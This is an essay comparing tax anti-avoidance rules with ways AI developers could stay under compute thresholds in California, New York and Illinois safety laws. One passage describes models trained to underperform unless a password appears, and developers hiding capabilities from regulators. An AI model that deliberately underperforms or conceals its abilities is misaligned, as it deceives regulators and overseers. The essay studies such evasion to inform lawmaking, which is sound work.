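An investment firm called Matco bought the right to 35% of the voting shares and all the non-voting shares, together 79% of the equity. It guaranteed Forbes's parent company at least $800,000 for the rest. Forbes needed Matco's consent to do almost anything except consider a new business that Matco would find, and if the parent refused that business, it would lose the guarantee. Matco's managing director bought 100 shares, partly to keep the contract from counting as a unanimous shareholder agreement, which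 could have given Matco control in law. Renamed Deans Knight, Forbes raised over $100 million from the public in March 2009, invested it in high-yield debt and deducted nearly $65 million of its old losses and expenses.

No court found that Matco had acquired control, but seven of the eight judges on the final appeal still held that the scheme was abusive. They distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. The voting control test was clear and gave ordinary businesses certainty, but its purpose was to stop unrelated buyers from acquiring companies for their losses, and Matco had achieved the same result as such a purchase by contract.

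A GAAR can therefore catch avoidance that stays below a numerical threshold, which ordinary interpretation cannot. A judge cannot read 35% as a majority, or 9.9 × 10^25 as 10^26, but under the Canadian test the judge asks instead whether the result defeats the reason for the threshold.

Justice Côté, dissenting, thought the majority had replaced a clear test with unbounded discretion. Parliament could have used a broader test of control, based on influence in practice, but had not adopted it for this provision. Côté argued that if legislators leave open a gap that anyone could foresee, they probably meant to. The majority's distinction seems the better reading of this provision, since a legislature can choose a simple test without approving of everything that falls just outside it. But the dissent should worry anyone drafting an AI law, because legislators who hear evidence about distillation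 and then set a compute limit that leaves it out invite the argument that they chose to permit it.

Parliament tightened the rule in 2024. It lowered the purpose threshold and made a significant lack of economic substance "an important consideration that tends to indicate" abuse. Signs of this include a circular flow of funds that leaves the taxpayer's risk unchanged, and an expected tax saving larger than the expected commercial return. The amendments also gave the authority three more years to reassess and added a penalty of 25% of the extra tax. A taxpayer that discloses the transaction properly avoids both. The penalty makes the rule at least partly penal, although in *Lipson v. Minister of National Revenue* (2009) the same court had called it "neither a penal provision nor a hammer to pound taxpayers into submission".

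### Britain's double reasonableness test

The UK deliberately enacted a narrower rule, called a general anti-*abuse* rule. In 2011, a group of tax experts led by the barrister Graham Aaronson had recommended targeting only abusive schemes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, the taxpayer wins even if the judge thinks they acted unreasonably, as long as someone else could reasonably disagree.

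The judge considers whether the arrangement's results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Having followed a practice that HMRC had accepted counts in the taxpayer's favour.

HMRC has to prove that the arrangement is abusive. Before it finally applies the rule, it must also consult the GAAR Advisory Panel, a committee of independent tax specialists. HMRC's *Information about the general anti abuse rule* explains that no HMRC staff sit on the panel and that members who disagree give separate opinions. These opinions don't bind anyone, but a court must take them into account. The rule has no clearance system, so a taxpayer cannot ask HMRC to approve a plan under it in advance. Since September 2016, a taxpayer who files a return claiming an abusive advantage has faced a penalty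 of 60% of that advantage.

HMRC's worked examples are useful to anyone drafting a numerical limit. Where a statute sets precise conditions, HMRC says taxpayers may assume their arrangements are acceptable if they meet those conditions and "there is no contrivance about what they have done". For example, a business that wants premises for up to 20 years may sign a renewable 10-year lease to avoid the higher stamp duty on a 20-year lease that it could end early. By the same standard, an AI company could stay under a limit by simply training a smaller model. Replacing 8 trillion tokens of text with a stronger model's answers is harder to classify, because distillation is an ordinary technique and only the company's reason for using it was unusual.

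HMRC concedes that this narrow rule can't reach many of the arrangements that caused an outcry in the press and Parliament shortly before it became law. Those arrangements relied on established international rules for dividing profits between countries, and HMRC does not treat benefiting from those rules as abuse.

### One leaseback under both tests

Suppose a leasing company buys delivery vans from a supermarket chain for 100 million and leases them back. It uses 20 million of its own money and borrows 80 million from a bank. The supermarket deposits 80 million with the same bank to cover the rent, puts 17 million into a bond that will eventually pay the leasing company 21 million, and keeps the remaining 3 million for taking part. Almost all the money goes back to the bank and the leasing company, which supplied it.

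The leasing company deducts 25 million in the first year, which at a tax rate of 25% cuts that year's tax bill by 6.25 million. It will pay more tax in later years, but it values the delay at 4 million. Apart from tax, it makes a profit of 1 million. In this example, both countries allow a deduction for the "cost" of equipment, have no special rules on leasing, and have long accepted leasebacks as a way to raise finance.

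Before 2024 the company would have won in Canada, because its position is very close to the lender's in *Canada Trustco*. Today it would fail the purpose test, and the provisions on economic substance would then count against it, because it bears almost no risk and its expected tax saving of 4 million exceeds its commercial return of 1 million. It could still argue that "cost" means the amount paid, but the court would have to treat the lack of substance as an important sign of abuse, and the company would probably lose. If it had not disclosed the deal, the penalty on the first year's tax would be about 1.56 million. Its best defence would be to cite *Canada Trustco* under an exception for taxpayers who reasonably relied on a court decision about an almost identical transaction.

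In Britain the company would probably keep its deduction. In its guidance, HMRC considers a very similar deal, the pipeline leaseback in *Mawson*, as if the GAAR had applied in 1993. HMRC calls the circular security arrangements contrived or abnormal, but notes that the tax result did not depend on them. Leasing of this kind was well established, and nothing in the law at the time required the owner to take any particular risk. HMRC concludes that a person could reasonably regard the deal as a reasonable course of action, although it had fought the real case up to the House of Lords.

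The two tests treat doubt in much the same way. The judges in *Canada Trustco* also held that a court may find abuse only where the opposite conclusion "cannot be reasonably entertained". The tests differ in what counts as evidence of abuse. In Canada, circular flows of money and a small commercial return now point towards abuse in every case. A British judge would weigh the same facts against accepted practice and the policy of the particular provision.

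The British answer would change if the company had designed its deal to get around a law against leasebacks secured in this way, such as the one Parliament passed in 1997. The two countries also agree about trading in losses. HMRC says nobody could reasonably defend complex transactions designed to sell losses to an unconnected company, so the *Deans Knight* scheme would probably fail in Britain too.

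### Why the Australian authority kept losing

Australia's rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, dates from 1981 and has no separate abuse test. The tax authority must identify a scheme and a tax benefit. It wins if an objective assessment of eight listed matters shows that someone took part in the scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit. As first enacted, the rule measured the benefit against what would have happened, or might reasonably be expected to have happened, without the scheme.

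Taxpayers began to argue that without the scheme they would have done nothing taxable. In *RCI Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2011), a company in the James Hardie building-materials group had transferred shares during a reorganisation, after taking steps that reduced the taxable gain. The Full Federal Court accepted that the group would not have made the transfer if it had faced the full tax bill, so there was no tax benefit to cancel, whatever the group's purpose. On this reasoning, the more tax a scheme saved, the more easily the taxpayer could show that it would not have acted without it.

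The Australian Parliament changed the comparison in 2013. When a court looks for a reasonable alternative to the scheme, it must now consider the scheme's substance and its results for the taxpayer but ignore the tax consequences, so RCI could no longer rely on the size of its tax bill.

Even with the new wording, the authority lost *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo, Inc* (2025) in the High Court by four votes to three. Schweppes Australia bottled PepsiCo's drinks under agreements that let it use the brands without a separate charge, and it bought the concentrate from a seller PepsiCo nominated. The authority argued that part of the concentrate price was really a taxable royalty for the brands. If that failed, it sought to apply the diverted profits tax, an anti-avoidance tax for large multinationals that uses the same comparison. The majority held that Schweppes had paid for concentrate,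 and that the authority's imagined alternatives, in which the price expressly included a royalty, were not reasonable substitutes for the bargain these unrelated businesses had struck. The three dissenters would have applied the diverted profits tax.

So an authority still has to describe a believable alternative. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer claimed that, without distillation, it would have trained a weaker model below the limit and been exempt anyway. In the running example, the company's original plan to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations is good evidence against this claim, but a regulator may never see such a plan.

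### The treaty test and the European directive

Many tax treaties now contain a principal purpose test, which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, developed to stop companies from routing income through whichever country has the best treaty. A government can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The taxpayer then keeps the benefit only by showing that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions. Under the general anti-avoidance rules in Canada and Britain, the tax authority has to prove abuse, which is better for a taxpayer with a doubtful case.

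Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive (2016) requires member states, when calculating corporate tax, to ignore an arrangement if it is "not genuine" and one of its main purposes was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. The words "to the extent" allow an authority to ignore an artificial step and leave the rest of the arrangement alone. But a company with a real commercial reason for the step has a stronger defence than it would in Canada, where such a reason does not rule out abuse.

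| Rule | Purpose test | Abuse test | Who must prove or disprove abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, since 2024 | Benefit was one of the main purposes | Result defeats the reason for the provisions; lack of substance points to abuse | Authority |
| Britain | Benefit was the main purpose or one of them | Nobody could reasonably regard it as reasonable | Authority |
| Australia, Part IVA | Benefit was the dominant purpose | None | Not applicable |
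| Treaty test | Benefit was one of the principal purposes | Benefit is contrary to the treaty's object and purpose | Taxpayer |
| EU, Article 6 | Benefit was the main purpose or one of them | Defeats the law's object or purpose and is not genuine | Article 6 does not specify |

### Targeted rules against general ones

A targeted rule gives taxpayers clearer notice, and officers can apply it without first arguing about Parliament's reasons. But a list of forbidden moves shows advisers which moves it omits. HMRC gives the example of a 2005 law that taxed certain shares as if they were loans, because companies had been disguising interest as growth in share value. The law taxed each year's change in the shares' value and accounted for most payments to shareholders, but its drafters overlooked one unusual kind.

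In the example, a company buys such shares in a connected company for £100 million. That company then gives the buyer £95 million in the overlooked form, an issue of bonus debentures, and the value of the shares falls to about £5 million. The buyer has lost nothing, but it claims a £95 million loss under a law that Parliament passed to prevent avoidance. HMRC would use the GAAR against the scheme. Similar schemes seem to be common in Canada. The majority in *Deans Knight* cited research by the law professor Jinyan Li showing that specific anti-avoidance rules are among the provisions that taxpayers have most often abused in GAAR cases.

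The Canadian government's 1987 white paper on tax reform also criticized targeted rules for complicating the law and for coming too late for transactions that taxpayers have already completed.

Critics of general rules object mainly to the uncertainty. The law firm Macfarlanes argued in *The GAAR* (2012) that the British rule would unsettle normal tax planning and might deter foreign investors, because it tests whether a scheme is reasonable rather than whether it is artificial. HMRC replies that the double reasonableness test gives the taxpayer the benefit of any reasonable doubt, and that its worked examples show which schemes the rule covers. The majority in *Deans Knight* added that a GAAR affects few transactions, mostly by well-advised parties who can judge the risk. Deans Knight's own prospectus had warned investors that the authority might successfully challenge the losses. The majority's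 point is a fair answer to Deans Knight, but would be less convincing to a small firm that could not afford the same advice.

Delay is harder to defend. Canada Trustco bought its trailers in December 1996, and the final judgment came in October 2005. Matco and Forbes signed their agreement in 2008, and Forbes, since renamed Deans Knight, lost its final appeal fifteen years later, in May 2023. By then, according to the accounting firm EY, Parliament had already added a targeted provision against that kind of planning. A tax authority can wait this long because it can still collect the money with interest, but after that long a safety regulator would be ruling on a model that nobody used any more.

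General and targeted rules can also support each other. HMRC treats a new targeted rule as a "keep off the grass" warning. Once Parliament has shown what it wants to stop, HMRC can more easily argue that a scheme exploiting a gap in the rule is abusive. Côté, in dissent, infers nearly the opposite, that a carefully drawn list shows what Parliament meant to leave out. Drafters can settle the point by stating in the statute that the list is not exhaustive and that the general rule applies to whatever the list omits.

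## How can a developer stay under a compute limit without making a safer model?

A developer could avoid a compute limit through technical schemes, which give a model more ability for each operation the law counts, or organisational ones, which change who does the work, where they do it or what they call it. Few of these schemes would surprise an engineer, so they are harder to spot than a tax scheme that uses a Delaware company that exists for six days.

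### Why legislators count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Large training runs take so much planning that a developer can tell before a run ends whether it will cross a compute threshold. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, repeats a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70–100 million.

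Scaling laws link training compute to capability. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as developers use more compute for training. But the prediction holds only if the training method stays the same. A developer with a better method, or with another model to learn from, can reach the same loss with fewer operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that can keep a developer under a compute limit without making the model safer. Their evidence runs to the end of 2024, when no known model had crossed 10^26 operations. They warn that it comes from experiments not designed to measure compute savings.

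### Training an existing model further

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training on a large amount of text gives it general abilities, and fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen set adapts it to a purpose such as following instructions. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. Counting all fine-tuning compute would be impractical, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

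Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the point at which fine-tuning amounts to retraining. In the Chinchilla study, a 2022 scaling experiment, the loss figures have a standard deviation of about 1%, so they treated a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. Loss in that study fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the compute. They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15% and proposed that further training should count towards the limit once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute.

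Suppose a developer has a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and trains it on general text for another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds a limit of 10^26 if the law counts the stages together, but neither stage reaches the limit if they are counted separately. The extra training is 37.5% of the original, so it would count under the 15% rule. On the same scaling law, it would cut the loss by almost 5%.

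However, the 15% rule creates a small gap of its own. A developer that stopped pre-training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations could add nearly 1.5 × 10^25 more without any of them counting. The real total would then be about 1.14 × 10^26, close to the 1.2 × 10^26 that the company in the running example first planned.

Newer evidence also casts doubt on the premise that fine-tuning is small and rarely changes general abilities. In March 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, released Composer 2. The company confirmed that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model,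 or twenty times the 15% mark. For Composer 2.5, the next version, Cursor's share rose to 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the company's gains came from post-training (everything done after pre-training), especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Under a law that counted only pre-training, the compute counted would not have changed in that time.

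### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, the best-known way of reusing one model to build another, uses a stronger model (the teacher) to train a new one (the student). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. This is generous, because several of their examples show that a student can be much smaller than its teacher, which is not the same as needing less compute to reach equal ability. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In the experiment they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

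The research group Epoch AI also settles on a lower figure in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It calls the evidence patchy but guesses that a developer can come close to the broad abilities of the best models with several times less compute, and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. The saving can be far larger on a single skill. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the saving was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Savings on single skills may matter more for a safety law, because one skill, such as finding flaws in software, can make a model dangerous.

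The developer with the 1.1 × 10^26-operation model could try to reach the same ability by distillation. The table leaves out the operations that the teacher model uses to write its answers.

| Route to the same ability | Operations the developer performs | Against a limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, stages added together | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above |
| Further training, stages counted separately | 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 | Below |
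| Another firm's teacher, 60% saving | 4.4 × 10^25 | Below |
| Another firm's teacher, tenfold saving | 1.1 × 10^25 | Below |
| Its own new teacher of equal ability, tenfold saving | 1.21 × 10^26 in all | Above, if the teacher counts |

The last row agrees with experiments by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), who trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Their paper, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a level of compute that grows with the size of the student. A developer that needs a teacher for just one student, and can't use one that somebody else has trained, would do better to train the student directly.

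The company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 needed to save less than a fifth of its planned compute, well within even the cautious estimates. But Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation loses its advantage when the student model has enough data, and the company's model had already been trained on 32 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It is also forty times larger than the largest model they trained, so the company's gain is plausible but not certain.

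Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover any student model whose teacher model was over the limit or divide the limit by ten for distilled models. The lower limit is meant for unusual cases, but it would be the normal one today. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists distillation in the training recipes of models from Google, DeepSeek, Nvidia and others.

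### Enlarging a model, or running it for longer

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model and then trains the whole. Because part of the larger model already works, it learns faster. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76%, so a model that would take 1.1 × 10^26 operations from scratch might take between 2.6 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^25. The 76% figure comes from an image model. The language models in the same studies, many of them versions of BERT and GPT-2 from 2018 and 2019, saved roughly 22 to 60%. Nobody has shown that these figures hold near 10^26 operations, or that any developer has used expansion to stay under a limit.

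The fourth technique adds no training. A developer can have a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or write many answers and keep the best. Both increase inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace about 100 times the training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

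A company near the limit would need much less extra compute per answer. On one mathematics test, sampling ten times as many answers helped as much as using five times the training compute. If that ratio also holds for small changes, a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 by using about 38% more compute on each answer.

Estimates since 2024 are no better supported. Ansari writes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that a capability needing 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough inference, but gives no data for those numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that 100 times more inference achieves as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data behind Ord's estimate thin. His estimate also covers only reinforcement learning, which is one stage of training,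 so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought cost might discourage this technique, since a developer pays for training once but for inference on every request. Their argument is reasonable for a product with millions of users but weaker for the harms that red lines address, because someone who wants a working design for a pathogen needs only one good answer and could afford to pay a thousand times the usual price for it. The person running the model may also not be its developer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, but a developer cannot know during training how long its customers will let the model run.

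### Changing the company, the place or the label

Yew and colleagues sort the ways a company might avoid obligations under the EU AI Act into three tiers: leaving the law's scope, qualifying for an exemption, or choosing a category with lighter requirements.

A firm could try to leave the scope of EU rules by running its AI system outside the EU and having a person there read the output and make a decision. It would then argue that only a human decision had reached the EU. This is conjecture, but Google has tried a related argument. When it was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, Google said that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs at issue and uploaded them from Illinois.

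The exemptions cover scientific research and open-source software. A company could label commercial work as research and later use the results in products, which would be easy if the same team did both kinds of work. Yew and colleagues cite Japan as a precedent, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. A company could also release a model as open source but withhold its documentation, or release one that almost no one else can afford to run. Critics already accuse AI firms of this "open-washing", though a firm might do it only for publicity.

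A developer that stays under a compute limit is choosing a more lightly regulated category. It could do the same by presenting a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, since the Act is stricter about systems intended for education. It could also report only the tests on which its model does badly. In experiments, researchers have trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude to score differently when the prompt contains a password. A company that used this method on a regulator would be concealing what its model can do, so it would probably be guilty of evasion rather than avoidance.

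Companies can also split the work. If one firm trains the model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, neither has performed 10^26. Moonshot and Cursor divided the work on Composer in this way, though nothing suggests that a compute limit influenced them. Dataconomy reports that Moonshot called the arrangement "part of an authorized commercial partnership". In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor also announces a larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute, which a company trying to stay below a threshold would not do.

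A developer can also combine several smaller models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers used six openly available models together, each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of answer quality. One such test is weak evidence that the combination is as capable as GPT-4o. It is also unclear how a law would count the models' compute. Spreading one training run over many sites does not reduce the number of operations, but it makes them harder to measure. Yew and colleagues point out that this could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had exceeded the limit.

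Keeping a model in-house has more serious consequences. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine an "incognito" teacher model that a developer trains above the limit and never releases, using it only to produce a student model below the limit. Harned describes a version in which the company never markets the teacher in Europe. Both scenarios are conjectures, and both depend on whether the authorities look at unreleased models. If they don't, no safety duties apply to the student released to the public or to the more capable teacher on the developer's servers.

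Developers' choice of jurisdiction in response to regulation is partly documented. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a government sets rules, companies comply or evade (used loosely to include exploiting loopholes), and the government either tolerates this or extends its enforcement, perhaps to conduct abroad. A company's last option is to withdraw. Meta and Apple, for example, have withheld some of their newest models from Europe or released them there late, citing unclear law. But a company that stays out of a market also gives up its customers there, so this is a poor example of avoidance. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also read President Trump's January 2025 order loosening federal AI policy as a possible invitation to move operations to the United States, but this is a forecast, not evidence that firms have moved.

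*AI regulation* (2025) argues that governments must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmenting the market. A country that accepts fragmentation can still protect its people from ordinary consumer harms, since a product not sold there will injure few of them. Accepting fragmentation protects them much less from a cyberattack or an epidemic, which can begin wherever the model is.

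### Why motive is hard to prove

Almost all of the ways to stay under a limit described here also save money. Busbridge and colleagues note that running a language model usually costs much more over its lifetime than pre-training it, so a developer has good reason to want a small model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 per coding task in independent tests, against $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen3 team found that distilling its smaller models took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

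Developers also have ordinary reasons to train teacher models they never release. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate experts in different subjects and distilling them all into one model. Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Because this is a normal step in production, a regulator that found an unreleased teacher on a company's servers could not treat it as proof of avoidance.

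The company in the running example could make a similar case. Distillation cut its training by 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which saved about $15–21 million at Clark's prices, before the cost of buying the stronger model's answers. The company could truthfully call this saving an important reason for the change. That might be enough to win under a test like Australia's, which turns on the dominant purpose. The argument would be less likely to succeed under Canada's newer wording, because avoiding the safety duties need only be one of the main purposes.

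The company's original plan is still the best evidence against it. But legal advice is often confidential, and a company that had learned from the episode would plan for 9.9 × 10^25 from the start, leaving no earlier version to find. A total 1% below a legal limit is suspicious because there are few engineering reasons for it, but that number alone proves little about one developer.

Pistillo and Villalobos's remedies avoid the problem because they don't depend on motive. If the teacher model was over the limit, the student model is covered, whatever the developer intended. But such a rule also covers developers who weren't trying to avoid the limit. For example, six people built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If those two models had been over the limit, Orca's developers would have owed the same safety duties as OpenAI.

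## What do the AI laws in force say about these moves?

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a rule that covered some student models because of their teacher models, but it removed the rule in March 2026, before it had ever applied. None of the four laws now covers a model because of its teacher, and none contains a general anti-avoidance rule. Whether a scheme works therefore depends on the laws' definitions, sometimes on only a few words in them.

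### How California counts

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. So the simplest way to avoid the threshold, splitting the training into stages, fails no matter how long the developer waits between them.

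SB 53 has no minimum like the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, so even small later runs count if they are fine-tuning. The company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations can add only 10^24 more without crossing the threshold, about 1% of what it has already used. Developers now use so much compute for reinforcement learning that this cap would seriously restrict what the company could do with its model.

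The company trained its model on a trillion tokens of answers from another model, the teacher. The definition does not mention the computation used to generate those answers. By a common rule of thumb, generating each token takes two operations per parameter, so a teacher with a trillion parameters would have used 2 × 10^24 operations. If those operations counted, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 and the company would exceed the threshold.

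A court might read "original training run" broadly enough to include them. Section 5, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". But the company could argue that the legislature knew its line was incomplete, because it found that models behind the frontier may need further legislation. Even a liberal reading could hardly include the operations used to train the teacher.

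The act also covers only foundation models, defined as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biology model is outside this definition, however much compute its developer uses.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Closing a gap in the California law now takes a new statute, and Canada adopted a general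 rule for tax because that method was slow.

### Who counts as the developer

Computing power is harder to count when two firms share the work. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. If one firm trains a model, an unrelated firm trains it further, and only their combined total exceeds that threshold, then arguably the result is a frontier model but neither firm is a frontier developer.

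Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Act leaves out the words about what the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so the second firm would find it harder to argue that the law does not apply.

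The Illinois act and the amended New York act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), also define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This works as a targeted anti-avoidance rule because a regulator could treat two cooperating firms as one developer. It would probably cover a commercial partnership like the one between Moonshot and Cursor if their model were large enough, but probably not a firm that downloads an open model and trains it further without contacting its maker. SB 53 does not define "person", although its failed predecessor, SB 1047, defined it with the same wording.

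A company might also try to avoid a developer's duties by buying a model that a shell company has trained. Under New York's original act, a buyer that acquired all the rights to a frontier model also took over the developer's duties, but the amended act has no such rule. After the sale, the shell could dissolve, much as the shell tenants in *Rossendale* did, and the buyer could say that it had never trained anything. In New York and Illinois, the state could reply that the shell and the buyer had acted in concert.

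New York and Illinois use the same $500 million revenue test as California to identify the "large" frontier developers, which have the heaviest duties. The test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under the same control. A developer therefore can't lower its counted revenue by moving sales to a subsidiary. It might be able to do so by letting an independent distributor sell the model and keep part of the revenue, because the distributor is not an affiliate.

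The revenue test also determines who can be fined. SB 53's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never published its transparency report would be breaking the law but could not be fined under this clause. New York's main penalties have the same restriction, as did those in the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, before enactment.

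For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales. The duties are also mild and mostly concern transparency. In Fleischer's terms, R is small, so few developers have much reason to spend money avoiding these laws. That would change if a state adopted the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models that, according to Cooley, New York dropped from its act.

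Moving the training run elsewhere does little by itself to avoid these laws. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the New York, California and Illinois laws all cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

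### The distillation clause New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally defined two kinds of frontier model. The first kind took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The second kind was made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, with more than $5 million of its own compute. At Clark's prices of $70–100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys between 5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations. A 13-billion-parameter model like Orca would have had to train on more than 60 trillion tokens to cost that much, so most small projects would have fallen outside the clause.

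It also had several gaps. The act defined distillation as a supervised learning technique in which a larger model (the teacher), or its output, is used to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its student was no smaller than the teacher, or that it was noticeably less capable. The developer could also have used the teacher to grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, which is arguably not supervised learning. And the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a model distilled from a student was exempt.

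The company in the running example might also have escaped the act's duties by spending too little. Its model would have been a frontier model if the teacher was a frontier model, larger than the company's model and about as capable, because the clause set no minimum share of distilled training. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. At Clark's prices, the company's 9.9 × 10^25 operations cost between $69 million and $99 million, so it would have had no duties unless it had trained other frontier models.

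Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended act has a new definition of a frontier model, which Cooley describes as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's, and it drops the distillation clause and the cost threshold. Dropping the distillation clause makes it harder to cover distilled models by interpretation, because a New York judge who counted the teacher model's compute would be restoring something the legislature had just removed.

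### California's abandoned performance test

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, began with a broader definition than any of these. The April 2024 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model trained on more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that a person could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks of general performance, compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

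This definition would have covered the company whatever its motive. By 2026, a developer training a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the benefit of two more years of research could hardly have expected it to perform worse than a 2024 model trained with slightly more compute. Because the definition fixed a level of performance rather than an amount of compute, the compute needed to meet it would have fallen as training methods improved.

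MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports critics' concerns that the rule would in time catch smaller models of similar general capability, even if they did worse on any given benchmark. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he did not want to cover start-ups or "folks who are creating smaller models", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. He removed the performance test and added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. In his commentary on the amendments, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi thought this severely weakened the bill.

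The critics were right that a yardstick fixed in 2024 would eventually have covered cheap models that people had come to accept. But the legislature could have kept the test and updated the yardstick. The cost requirement that replaced the test created a new gap, because at Clark's prices a run just over 10^26 operations might cost less than $100 million, and computing prices tend to fall.

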